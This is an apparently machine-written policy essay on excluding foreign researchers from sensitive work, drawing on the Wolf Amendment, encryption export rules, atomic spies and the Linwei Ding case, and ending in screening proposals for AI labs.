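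Critics say the amendment pushed China into building its own space station. *Bad Idea*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that China began developing its station because it had no way to contribute to the International Space Station, and that the amendment gave it a reason to move faster.

The dates don't support the first half of this claim. A Chinese committee set up in February 1987 chose a space station as the goal of the human spaceflight programme, and the Politburo's Standing Committee approved the plan on 21 September 1992, more than 18 years before the amendment. China flew an unmanned capsule in 1999 and an astronaut in 2003. Charles Bolden, who ran NASA from 2009 to 2017, told the Secure World Foundation panel that he had climbed into a module of Tiangong, China's first station, on a visit before the law passed. China launched that module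 in 2011, a few months after Congress acted, which was too soon for any country to have designed and built it in response.

Earlier exclusion is also a weak explanation for China's space station programme. Kulacki and Lewis trace the programme to President Reagan's 1983 speech on missile defence, which set off a debate in Beijing about falling behind in technology. Four senior scientists took their case directly to Deng in 1986, and the space experts who followed them thought that a permanent station would be the mark of a great power in the twenty-first century. American competition helped cause the Chinese station, but China did not start the programme in response to being excluded.

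If the United States had invited China onto the International Space Station in 2011, Chinese astronauts might well have visited it. Bolden said his staff spent the rest of President Obama's time in office drafting an agreement, using the one with Russia as a template. An invitation in the mid-1990s could have changed more, because the Chinese programme still had powerful opponents who wanted to spend the money on something else, and their opposition faded after the 1999 flight. By 2011 China would probably have accepted an invitation and kept building its own station.

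The claim that the amendment made China go faster is harder to test. Bolden believed China had kept to the pace it set in 2010. He had wanted cooperation and thought the amendment a mistake, so he had no obvious motive to play down the harm it did. He also said it had failed to slow China, partly because NASA already had safeguards against losing its technology. If he is right on both points, the amendment neither sped up nor slowed the Chinese programme much.

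The law may have affected who works with whom. NASA encouraged its partners on the International Space Station, whom the law did not bind, to cooperate with China. The Italian astronaut Samantha Cristoforetti trained with the Chinese for a possible flight to Tiangong, but the flight never happened. The more persuasive concern in the CSIS essay is that countries wanting to send people into orbit after the International Space Station retires will turn to Beijing.

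Supporters of the law answer that cooperation would have given China more than it gave the United States. In Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment*, Dean Cheng of the Potomac Institute pointed out that the Chinese military is involved even in civil space science, including at prominent universities. The law has also been enforced less strictly than either side tends to assume. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security* (2026), hundreds of NASA-supported papers may have broken it through bilateral work with Chinese co-authors. The past fifteen years therefore provide little evidence of what a strictly enforced restriction would do.

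NASA went further on 5 September 2025, when it shut out Chinese citizens who held US visas. AFP's *NASA blocks Chinese citizens from working on space programs* (2025) reports, citing Bloomberg, that they could previously contribute as contractors or students, but not as staff. *Trump admin escalates space race with China*, by Freedman and Wattles for CNN, reports that the new rule bars them from NASA's buildings, video calls and supercomputers. CNN's sources at the agency said the rule affected hundreds of people, while NASA said it affected fewer than 100. Many worked on subjects such as climate science.

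This rule came far too late to explain China's progress. By August 2026, according to WTOP News' *Una nueva carrera espacial se desarrolla en el polo sur* (2026), China had a modern orbiting laboratory, had brought back the only soil samples from the far side of the Moon and was preparing a robotic mission to the lunar south pole. A few returning climate modellers would add little to China's space programme. The rule does more immediate harm to the research they were doing for NASA, which now has to find people to finish it.

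In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed rules for federal grants that would in effect extend the Wolf Amendment to every agency, according to a Washington Post report relayed in Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026). Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in publicising the outcry. Congress has barred the office from finalising the rules through 11 December 2026, as Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026) explains.

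### Encryption written outside the United States

In the 1990s, United States export law restricted American programmers' work on strong encryption. It treated the software as a weapon, and putting the source code on the internet counted as exporting it because foreigners could download it. In 1996 the government moved most civilian encryption from the arms rules to the Commerce Department's export rules, which also required Americans to get a licence before giving foreigners technical help to develop encryption abroad.

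American companies could sell strong encryption at home but had to weaken it for most foreign customers, often to a 40-bit key, which has about a trillion possible values. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, took about eight days to decrypt a message protected by the export version of Netscape's web browser, using otherwise idle computers to try possible keys.

OpenSSL, one of the most widely used pieces of encryption software, grew out of these rules. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed Kerberos, a system that lets users prove their identity over a network. To publish it abroad, the institute removed the encryption and released the rest under the name Bones. Eric Young, a programmer in Australia, wrote the missing part. He and Tim Hudson then wrote SSLeay, a free library of code for secure web connections. In 1998 a group based mainly in Europe turned SSLeay into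 OpenSSL, which much of the world's web traffic later depended on.

OpenBSD is a free operating system run from Calgary by Theo de Raadt. Canada's export rules exempted software that anyone could freely copy, so the project deliberately had its encryption code written outside the United States. It kept US-based programmers off that code because American officials could otherwise have argued that it was an American export. Americans could still work on the rest of the system. In 1999 the project released OpenSSH, a program for logging in securely to distant computers, which it developed from work by the Finnish programmer Tatu Ylönen.

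Without the export rules, Americans would probably have written more of this software. They had already invented the protocol that SSLeay implemented, and MIT's own version of Kerberos contained the encryption that Young had to replace. But an American patent on RSA, the main method of exchanging keys, also discouraged free versions in the United States until September 2000, so some of this code would have come from abroad anyway.

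Repealing a rule that sent a project abroad does not bring the project back once its people and habits are established there. The United States largely freed publicly available source code from export controls in January 2000, but OpenBSD stayed in Calgary and OpenSSL's main developers remained mostly in Europe.

Qian's country pushed him out, and he then helped a rival. In this case nobody had to move, because the methods were already in textbooks and capable programmers lived in Australia, Canada and Finland, so the rule mainly decided who could take part. In the formula, the harm falls under *s*, the loss of pace at home, and *d* is close to zero because no displaced Americans went to work for anyone else. The share of leakage that the rule stopped, *c*, was also low for the knowledge itself. In 1997, for example, the makers of PGP, an email encryption program, published its source code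 as printed books, which the rules allowed, and volunteers in Europe scanned them back into a computer.

The rule kept weak encryption in many foreign products for most of the decade, which probably helped American intelligence read other people's messages. Americans could still use foreign software, because the law restricted exports, not imports. RSA Data Security, an American company, hired Young and Hudson to build a product in Australia that it could sell abroad. The United States lost some of its lead in writing encryption software, but its companies and citizens kept using the best available. The rule also caused a later security problem, because many websites still accepted the weakened keys in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could force browsers to use them.

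### When a displaced researcher helps a rival

The cases suggest that a displaced researcher adds much to a rival country only if they know something that few others there know. Qian did in 1955, when hardly anyone in China had worked on a large rocket. An American cryptographer who moved to Calgary in 1997 would have been welcome, but the project there was managing without one.

The new country also needs the means and the will to use that knowledge. China funded Qian's missiles but refused to fund his plan to send up astronauts, and the two projects had very different results. Britain could afford to build a bomb after 1946, though it took almost six years. The same condition applies to the Chinese AI researchers who have gone home more recently, but China can meet it more easily now than in Qian's day.

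The last condition is that researchers can continue the work without their original laboratory. Frisch and Peierls needed little more than paper to estimate the size of a bomb, and an encryption programmer needs only a computer, but rockets need test stands and factories. In 1958 Wang Xiji, an engineer who had studied at Virginia Tech, took charge of a new institute in Shanghai that had none of the Soviet equipment or instructors available to Qian's Academy. His team tested its first engine in an air force hangar, but the rocket never flew. In February 1960 a smaller one, which they fuelled with a bicycle pump, climbed eight kilometres. Nine months later Qian's engineers launched their copy of a Soviet missile with a range of several hundred kilometres.

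## How much knowledge leaks through foreign staff

Klaus Fuchs is the hardest case for anyone who would let foreign scientists do secret work. Peierls recruited Fuchs, a German refugee who became a British citizen, to the British bomb project in 1941 and vouched for him. *What did you do to them Klaus?* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023) reports that MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had concerns but cleared him anyway.

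American officials never investigated Fuchs. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report by the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, explains that Britain certified him as trustworthy and the US Army made no further inquiry. In New York he was one of three Britons with complete access to the work on gaseous diffusion, the method of separating uranium-235 that the United States still used in 1951. From August 1944 to June 1946 he worked at Los Alamos, where he knew the bomb designs and the early ideas for a hydrogen bomb. He gave the Soviet Union detailed written data on all of it. He pleaded guilty at his trial in March 1950.

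### How much time the spies saved

Estimates of how much spies sped up the Soviet bomb range from one year to ten. Gordon Dean, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in November 1950 that Fuchs had sped it up by one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The Joint Committee's staff put the gain from Fuchs and three others at 18 months or more. The Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates of about two years for all the spies together. The New York Times science writer William Laurence thought Fuchs had saved the Soviets at least three years and possibly ten.

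Much of the disagreement is over whether the Soviet Union was short of designs or of materials. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet project, says that Fuchs supplied a rather detailed description of the plutonium bomb and that the first Soviet bomb copied its design. Fuchs also told Soviet physicists that some plutonium atoms split spontaneously, which ruled out a simpler kind of bomb. They could not have discovered this themselves at the time because they had no plutonium to test.

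But a bomb is ready only when both its design and its material are ready. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get its uranium. By 1951 about 200,000 people were mining it in Eastern Europe. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, first promised a bomb in 1947, but plutonium production ran into trouble and he had to shut down the first production reactor for a year. If the plutonium would have been ready in mid-1949 with or without spies, the stolen design saved time only if Soviet physicists would have needed longer than that to finish their own. If they would have needed until 1951, for example, it saved two years. Holloway thinks they could have built a bomb without the intelligence, though more slowly.

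The committee's estimate of 18 months is less convincing in this light. Its staff argued that the American project would have been at least 18 months further ahead if it had known early in the war what the Soviet Union knew by the end of 1945. But that measures how much the secrets would have helped a country with plenty of uranium. The staff also gave great weight to information about gaseous diffusion, which cannot have helped the 1949 test much because the Soviet Union had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Laurence's estimate of ten years is even harder to believe, since it implies that without the secrets a country with strong physicists and Stalin's unlimited support would not have tested a bomb until 1959.

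Spying seems to have saved the Soviet bomb project one to two years. Stalin ordered work on a uranium bomb in September 1942, 83 months before the first Soviet test, so the spies added between 0.14 and 0.29 months of progress per month. The 0.3 used for *l* in the earlier invented example is therefore close to the upper estimate for one of history's most famous leaks.

### The American-born spies

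Los Alamos had other spies besides Fuchs. David Greenglass, a machinist from New York, gave a courier sketches of the explosive lenses used for implosion. The Joint Committee's staff ranked him last of the four betrayers they knew about, because he lacked the training to supply the mathematics the Soviets wanted. Theodore Hall, also American-born, was the youngest physicist on the Manhattan Project. The public learned about him only in the mid-1990s, when the government released decrypted Soviet messages (Pruitt, History.com). In 2019 two historians identified another American spy, the engineer Oscar Seborer (*Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*, The Moscow Times, 2019).

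In 1951 the known spies at Los Alamos were Fuchs and Greenglass, so half of them were foreign. More have since been identified, and the foreign share is now a quarter. That share understates the damage done by Fuchs, who almost certainly did the most, but the change shows why governments shouldn't judge foreigners by the spies they happen to have caught. Investigators find more spies where they look harder. In 1946 a British court convicted Allan Nunn May, a British-born physicist, of passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. Kassimeris and Price report that MI5 responded by re-examining its files on atomic physicists who were foreign-born or seemed to be on the far left.

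What a nationality rule would have stopped depends on how officials wrote it:

- A rule admitting only US citizens would have kept Fuchs out of Los Alamos, along with the 18 other members of the British Mission who worked there, including Frisch and Peierls. It would have let in Greenglass, Hall and Seborer.
- A British rule based on citizenship would only have delayed Fuchs until his naturalisation in 1942.
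- A British rule based on birthplace would have stopped him, but also the two refugees whose memorandum started the project.

A rule against foreign-born staff would not have stopped John Cairncross, the British-born official who passed the MAUD Committee's report to Soviet intelligence in 1941. Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's security chief, suspected a trap until information arrived by another route, so a second source was useful even when it repeated the first. The rule would have excluded the German-born Klaus Fuchs but not the American-born Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, though neither of them had seen as much as Fuchs.

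Excluding 18 honest colleagues to remove one spy is a far better ratio than most bans could achieve. Even so, the Joint Committee's staff, who had just catalogued the damage from spying, wrote that American scientists almost unanimously believed the project would have been materially delayed without the British and Canadians.

The spies' politics would have been a better warning than their nationality. The committee's staff traced all four betrayals mainly to communism, and Britain had known since 1941 that the Gestapo listed Fuchs as a communist, though it could not check. *The Mysterious Affair at Peierls (Part 2)*, on the blog Coldspur, reproduces a passage in which Max Born, Fuchs's former supervisor, wrote that Fuchs "never concealed" his communism. The blog's writer is deeply suspicious of Peierls too. Today's senators worry more that foreign staff will be coerced into spying than that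 they will spy out of conviction. Nationality is a better guide to the risk of coercion, because a government can more easily put pressure on its own citizens' relatives than on other people's.

### Britain after Fuchs

In April 1950, a month after the trial, Prime Minister Attlee set up a committee that recommended "positive vetting", a much deeper investigation of people in about 1,000 sensitive posts. His government accepted the recommendation that November. Kassimeris and Price describe how the new climate affected scientists who were never proved disloyal.

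Boris Davison, a British national who had grown up in Russia, was a senior scientist at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre. MI5 feared that Moscow would put pressure on him through his parents, who still lived there. Attlee judged him too important to lose and personally accepted the political risk. Fuchs, interviewed in prison, called him "probably the most trustworthy individual" at Harwell. Churchill's government eased him out in 1953, the story reached the Daily Express, and he left for Toronto the next year.

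Peierls lost access to classified papers in 1957 because of American worries, although MI5 did not consider him a security risk. He kept his professorship but resigned as a consultant to Harwell and did not return until 1963. In the 14 years to 1964, the government moved only 12 people out of their posts because they were foreign-born, had relatives behind the Iron Curtain, or both. The scientists Harwell never hired are harder to count. According to the Express, Harwell decided in 1953 to recruit only British-born scientists with British parents.

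The tightening may also have given the Soviet Union a first-rate physicist. Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born reactor specialist at Harwell, told its security officer in 1950 that he had communist relatives, and the two agreed that he should move to a university. That September he fled to the Soviet Union. No evidence has emerged that he passed on secrets before then. He later blamed witch-hunts and the pressure of vetting. He had an obvious motive to say so, but if this was true, part of the harm from the tightening belongs under *d*, the rival's gain from displaced people. Kassimeris and Price think it impossible to know whether the new measures stopped any other spies.

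### Linwei Ding

AI has no known equivalent of Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. The best-documented case of an insider taking AI secrets is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Over about a year he moved more than 500 confidential files to a personal account, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The files described the hardware and software of the data centres where Google trains large models. A Chinese start-up offered him a job as its chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. Prosecutors said that while he was promoting it there, an intern used his Google identity card to make it look as though he was at the office.

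In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. That April Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, told Congress that an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers had prompted the thefts. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. In August Judge Vince Chhabria found too little evidence of this and threw out the seven espionage counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood, a better result than prosecutors got in several China Initiative cases. Chhabria called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and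 feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

A judge sentenced Ding to about a year in prison. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, and in October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies connected to him, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is also appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. His lawyers say his company, Zhisuan, is defunct, so China probably gained little from it, though others may have obtained the files.

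Ding became a permanent resident of the United States in 2021, the year before he started copying files. The deemed-export rule therefore did not cover him, and the bar at the weapons laboratories would not have either. Only a ban that also covered green-card holders would have kept him out. Even that ban would not have covered Chenguang Gong, an engineer with both American and Chinese citizenship who transferred more than 3,600 files from a company in the Los Angeles area. The files included technology for detecting missile launches. The Justice Department announced a sentence of 46 months.

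### Other ways out of an AI lab

Hackers can steal secrets without help from staff. Mahmood describes a Chinese group that sent OpenAI's employees highly personalised deceptive emails, and says insiders believe foreign states regularly steal the weights of leading models. If the insiders are right, the biggest thefts may not require a spy inside the company, although Mahmood notes that a spy can show hackers where to look. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, adds that companies are now writing down what their engineers know so that AI agents can use it. Hackers could then steal know-how that used to exist only in people's heads.

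A rival can also hire people who know the secrets. China has used rewards and coercion to bring AI researchers home, and Lohn thinks American policies that repelled foreign talent helped it do so. Excluding foreign staff makes it easier for rivals to hire them.

Some of the most valuable knowledge gets out because its owners publish it. Soviet researchers learned from a 1940 New York Times article how far American and German nuclear work had advanced, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Peierls published his formula for critical mass, and Holloway says two Soviet physicists used it to work out that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of uranium. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind almost all leading language models, and no known spying in AI has revealed anything as valuable.

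Finally, knowledge can leak through distillation, which is training a model on a rival model's answers. AI companies are exposed to this because they depend on selling the public access to their work. Los Alamos sold no such access and had no comparable problem. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all accused Chinese developers of distillation, though Mahmood concedes that its effect is hard to estimate.

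Nobody seems to have measured how much each route contributes to leakage. The share of leakage that a staff ban stops, *c*, is at most the share that passes through staff multiplied by the excluded group's share of staff leakage. If staff account for half of all leakage and foreign nationals for half of what staff leak, *c* is at most a quarter. For the atomic bomb, *c* could have been well over half, because spies inside the project were so important and Fuchs was the most important of them.

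### One spy in a thousand

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a company has 1,000 foreign employees and 4,000 citizens, with one spy in each group.

| | Foreign staff | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Spies | 1 | 1 |
| Innocent people | 999 | 3,999 |
| Chance that any one employee is a spy | 0.1% | 0.025% |

A foreign employee is four times as likely as a citizen to be a spy. But a ban on foreign staff would remove 999 innocent people for every spy it removed, and it would do nothing about spies who are citizens.

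If the two spies do equal damage and staff account for half of all leakage, the ban stops a quarter of the total. With the earlier example's figures, where *l* is 0.3 and the total loss is 0.12, the benefit is 0.075 months a month, so the lead shrinks by 0.045 months a month, or about half a month over a year.

If ten of the foreign staff are spies instead of one, the ban stops about 45 per cent of all leakage, and the lead grows by about 0.016 months a month. It still removes 990 innocent people. Even when one foreign employee in a hundred is a spy, which would be an alarming rate, the ban gains the developer barely more than it loses. The benefit could be smaller if the rival recruits someone else. Greenglass gave the Soviets a list of people at Los Alamos who he thought might also help.

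### When one theft could erase the lead

These figures assume steady leakage, but people who favour exclusion mostly fear a single large theft. Suppose there is still one spy in each group, as in the first example, but either spy might also steal a model's weights and wipe out a lead of seven months. Without such thefts, the ban shortened the lead by 0.54 months a year. It now makes up for that loss if it lowers the yearly chance of a theft by about 8 percentage points, or by 1.5 points if the lead is three years. A company can't easily rule out a risk that small, so even a rare theft can justify a ban that otherwise shortens the lead.

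Even Fuchs's spying did not erase the American lead, because the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, and without the spies it would probably have been alone for five or six. Someone who steals an AI model's weights needs only enough chips to run it, so the theft takes effect much sooner. The company that lost the model still has its researchers and can train a better one, but that may come too late if the theft happens when the lead matters most.

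This argument is strongest for the people who could take the weights. If 20 of the 1,000 foreign employees can access them, excluding those 20 prevents most of the thefts the argument is about. A spy among the other 980 could still help hackers get in, but that is a weaker reason to dismiss all 980.

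## Whether screening individuals can replace nationality rules

To keep those 980 people, and perhaps some of the other 20, the company has to decide whom it can trust with what. Defence contractors and chip makers already do this under export law.

### Licensing one person

A company usually starts with a technology control plan. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs* list six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. In practice, locks and file permissions keep most people away from controlled material, and the company checks each employee before granting access. Government laboratories use similar controls. According to Physics Today, one physicist who moved out of Livermore because of the 2025 bar had been allowed to use only certain computers there, without administrator rights on their own computer.

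If an employee needs technology that requires a licence, the company applies for one in that person's name. Under BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024), the company submits their passport, visa and work permit, its control plan, and a letter describing which technology they will see, where, and how they will use it. Describing the use as "for research purposes" is too vague. The company also submits a résumé that covers education, jobs, publications and military service, and explains any gaps.

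CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* reports that BIS has nine days for a first review of a license application and may then refer it to other agencies, which have 30 days to make a recommendation. Committees settle disagreements. BIS must resolve the case or refer it to the president within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the applicant to answer questions.

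BIS's policy is to approve an application if it sees no unacceptable risk that the technology will reach unauthorised users and if the company accepts its conditions. The employee promises in writing not to pass the technology on. Each year the company reports any change in the employee's visa or job and, if the employee has left, where they went, if it knows. The licence ends if the employee's visa lapses.

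BIS can also restrict what a licensed employee sees. Older standard conditions in BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Nationals* limited a foreign chip engineer to the minimum technology needed for the job. They barred anything beyond the 65-nanometre generation of chips, anything about designing lithography machines, and "neutral network technology", almost certainly a misprint for neural networks, the technique behind today's AI models.

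### Delays and refusals

BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The average was 38 days in 2023, Zheng (2026) notes in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*. Her survey for the US-China Business Council concerns licensing under the second Trump administration, but the average had already reached 60 days in 2024, so most of the slowdown happened before that administration began.

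These averages cover every kind of export, and BIS does not give a separate one for deemed-export licences, which let a foreign employee see technology. They also leave out applications that are still waiting. Two-thirds of the companies Zheng surveyed had licences pending for at least three months, and 35 per cent complained of delays in deemed-export licences. Some said the delays made it harder to recruit foreigners and staff research projects. But only 31 companies answered, and companies with a grievance are more likely to answer such a survey.

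BIS rarely refuses these licences outright. In 2020 it denied 3 of 482 applications to release technology to Chinese nationals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2022). So few denials don't prove that screening is lenient, because companies seldom apply when they expect a refusal, as CSET's *BIS Best Data Practices* explains. Officials also return some applications without deciding them. Across all exports to China in the 2022 fiscal year, they approved 69.9 per cent of applications and denied or returned the rest, Shepardson reported for Reuters.

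The licence system covers few foreign workers. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that between fiscal years 2004 and 2009 the government issued about 1.05 million visas for high-technology jobs to people from 13 countries of concern and licensed about 3,200 people from those countries to receive controlled technology, or about one for every 330 visas. Most of the other visa holders probably never needed such technology, but GAO warned that some employers might not know about the licence requirement.

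In the field closest to AI, the US government has left much of the decision to companies. Since October 2022 they have not needed a licence to release technology covered by certain controls on advanced computing and chip-making to Chinese nationals in the United States, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*. The law firm was summarising an audit by the Commerce Department's inspector general (OIG, 2024). The auditors checked 76 approved licences for exports to China and found that none broke the rules. This shows that officials followed their procedures, but not whether any of the technology later leaked.

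### What counts as a contact

Section 126.18 of the American arms regulations, ITAR, is the most detailed American rule for judging employees by their ties. It covers foreign companies that receive American defence technology. Suppose a British company has American missile drawings under licence and employs an engineer who is a citizen of a third country. The company can show the engineer unclassified drawings without asking the State Department if the engineer has a British government security clearance. If not, the company can instead screen the engineer for "substantive contacts" with listed countries, including China, and have them sign a non-disclosure agreement.

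Besides travel, continuing contacts and business ties, eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees* lists a home or a salary in such a country and continued allegiance to it.

Nationality alone does not bar anyone, but an employer must presume that an employee with substantive contacts in China poses a risk of diversion unless the State Department decides otherwise. The employer must also keep its screening records for five years.

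Guidance from the State Department (2011) stresses full disclosure and requires employees to report promptly any approach from a listed country. It describes the relevant contacts as relationships that pose a risk of diversion. This is much narrower than the regulation's wording, under which a Chinese engineer who phones their mother in Chengdu has continuing contact with a Chinese national. A company that counts every such call will presume nearly all its Chinese staff to be a risk, but most would probably pass if it instead asked whether the mother works for a missile factory or whether anyone has approached the engineer through her.

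American employers can't use this exemption at home. ITAR has a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals, so an American company is unlikely to be allowed to show a Chinese engineer drawings that a British company could, in principle, show the same person after checking their contacts. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Regulations to Be Amended*, the State Department once proposed deleting the section's phrase about nationality but said its approach to vetting would not change. The phrase was still there in June 2026.

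### Three levels of access at an AI lab

The proposal on Just Security would adapt these procedures for AI by matching checks to a person's job. The company from the earlier example, with 1,000 foreign employees and 4,000 citizens, might sort its staff as follows. The numbers are again invented.

| Level of access | Foreign staff | Citizens | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 880 | 3,520 | Immigration status and government lists of restricted people |
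| Unreleased models and weapons-related tests | 100 | 400 | The same, plus a review of substantive contacts |
| Moving the weights or disabling safeguards | 20 | 80 | The same, plus a detailed questionnaire, a review of finances and foreign influence, and continuous vetting |

Suppose a company hires a Chinese citizen on a work visa to improve its phone app. The company checks their visa, compares their name with the lists, and lets them start.

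A year later, the researcher asks to help develop a model that the company has not released. Reviewers now ask about travel to China and any property, income or business partners there. They learn that the researcher visits their parents in China every New Year and has no other ties there. The company grants access and records all of the researcher's prompts and the model's responses. Ordinary control plans track who opens which file, but a model can produce controlled information that was never in a file.

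The company still keeps the researcher away from tests of whether the model can help someone build a weapon, because the answers might count as technical data under the arms rules, and the State Department would refuse a licence. If only the Commerce Department's rules could apply, the company could apply for a licence and keep the researcher off the tests while it waited.

Later the researcher applies to join the team that looks after the weights. The company asks about their parents' jobs, their debts and whether officials have approached them, and it repeats the checks for as long as they stay. It may still reject them, and if it accepts them, it can require a second person to approve any copying of the weights.

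The arms rules are therefore strictest about the tests, although a stolen copy of the weights could damage the company's lead far more, because a rival couldn't run the model from a test report or a list of dangerous answers. A lab that only wanted to comply with export law might monitor its evaluators closely but barely monitor its system administrators.

Licensing delays would slow this company only slightly on average. If all 100 foreign employees at the middle level needed a licence and each lost 62 days out of two years, the company would lose about 0.17 per cent of its working time. Even if each of them contributed as much as five average employees, the loss would be under 1 per cent, or about 2.5 per cent if the wait were 180 days. More than half of the exporters in the CSIS survey reported average reviews longer than 180 days. The earlier comparison with a ban assumed that screening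 slows the home country by 2 per cent, which seems about right if licences take 180 days and too high if they take two months. But the delay would be serious if the whole project were waiting for something that only one of the 100 could do.

### Britain and Canada

Britain screens many foreign researchers before they arrive. Under its Academic Technology Approval Scheme, postgraduate students and researchers in certain sensitive subjects need a certificate from the Foreign Office before they can get a visa. Citizens of the European Union, the United States, Japan and several other countries are exempt.

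The Guardian reported in 2023 that the Foreign Office had rejected 1,104 scientists and postgraduate students in 2022, up from 128 in 2020 and 13 in 2016. Part of the increase happened because the government extended its vetting scheme from students to researchers in 2021. Without the number of applicants, we can't calculate a refusal rate from these figures, but much of the 85-fold increase in six years probably came from officials becoming stricter. A government that decides case by case can shut out many more people without announcing a ban.

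Canada screens researchers by their institutional ties. Since May 2024, its federal funding agencies have refused grants for work on listed sensitive technologies if anyone on the project is affiliated with, or receives funding from, one of about 100 named institutions. Most of these are Chinese, and the rest are Russian or Iranian. The rule excludes a Canadian with a second post at a listed university but not a Chinese citizen with no such tie. It is easy to apply because researchers declare their own affiliations. Those who give up the affiliation become eligible again.

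In Britain, as under the American deemed-export rule, nationality determines who must be checked, and other evidence can then determine the result. Canada's rule does not consider nationality, but it would not detect someone whom a foreign government had privately recruited or had threatened through relatives.

### Spies who would pass

The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs passed Britain's checks. A nationality rule would have missed the American-born spies Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, and a review of foreign contacts probably would have too. These cases are evidence against relying on any check made before someone is hired.

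Linwei Ding's case is more favourable to screening. His green card put him outside the rules on foreign persons, but a review of substantive contacts would have looked for ties like his job offer from a Chinese start-up and the company he founded in China. Google would have had to repeat the review after hiring him, because he had worked there for about three years when the copying began. He might have lied, but reviewers could have compared his answers with his travel and with public records of his company.

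Coercion is harder to detect, because a person's record may be clean until someone threatens their family. The State Department's requirement to report approaches is meant for this situation, but it works only if employees expect help when they come forward. An employee who thinks reporting a threat will end their career has good reason to keep quiet, and Bruno Pontecorvo had lost his place at Harwell because he was open about his relatives. A lab could promise to move employees who report threats to less sensitive work at the same pay, which would cost far less than a theft.

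Screening also depends on what people disclose, and researchers are careless about paperwork. Michael Shannon, a former government investigator whose company sells risk assessments, told Physics Today that 75 to 80 per cent of US-funded researchers with international connections had failed to report something. He thought only 3 to 5 per cent of these omissions were deliberate. If he is right, a screener who investigates every omission will look into 20 to 33 of them for each deliberate one, and most of the deliberate ones may be due to embarrassment rather than espionage. Tam Dao, who ran research security at Rice University, said that funding agencies try to approve grants, and ask researchers to end a collaboration or refuse a foreign payment before they reject an application.

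This carelessness is a reason to concentrate the deeper checks on the 100 people with access to the weights. Investigators can interview 100 people properly and verify what they say, but they could not do that for 5,000. A shallow check of everyone would produce many false alarms, and a trained spy would prepare good answers for it.

### Secret inquiries and government help

Most leading American AI labs have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act makes confidential background checks difficult. An employer who hires an outside firm to investigate someone must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent companies from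 checking for foreign influence, because they should not share a counterintelligence assessment with a candidate.

Lyons has a point about sources, since a report that mentions a meeting in Shenzhen may reveal who told investigators about it. But the right to a copy protects people from mistakes, which are easy to make when many Chinese names look identical in Latin letters. The law also lets a lab ask its own employees about travel and income. Putting the same questions to everyone at the same level of access reduces the risk of a discrimination claim and may catch a citizen with something to hide.

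The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced AI. These partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting." Just Security's article proposes that the government keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation about access. It also suggests that Congress could override the California procedures for a defined set of sensitive jobs and leave them in place for everyone else.

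This would answer the objection about secrecy, but it would protect the employee less than California law does. A lab would almost certainly follow an unexplained "no" from an intelligence agency, and the employee would have nothing to contest. An independent official with access to the file could review refusals without showing the file to the lab, but neither the memorandum nor the article provides for one.

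The memorandum's partnerships are voluntary, as Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* notes, and they depend on Congress providing money. The memorandum sets no limit on how long a check may take and does not specify which employees the government would vet. The Energy Department is one of the agencies that would help, but according to Cotton and his colleagues, its counterintelligence office already has more Chinese visitors than it can vet. If they are right, checks on the labs' employees would add to that backlog.

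## How far leadership in AI depends on foreign researchers

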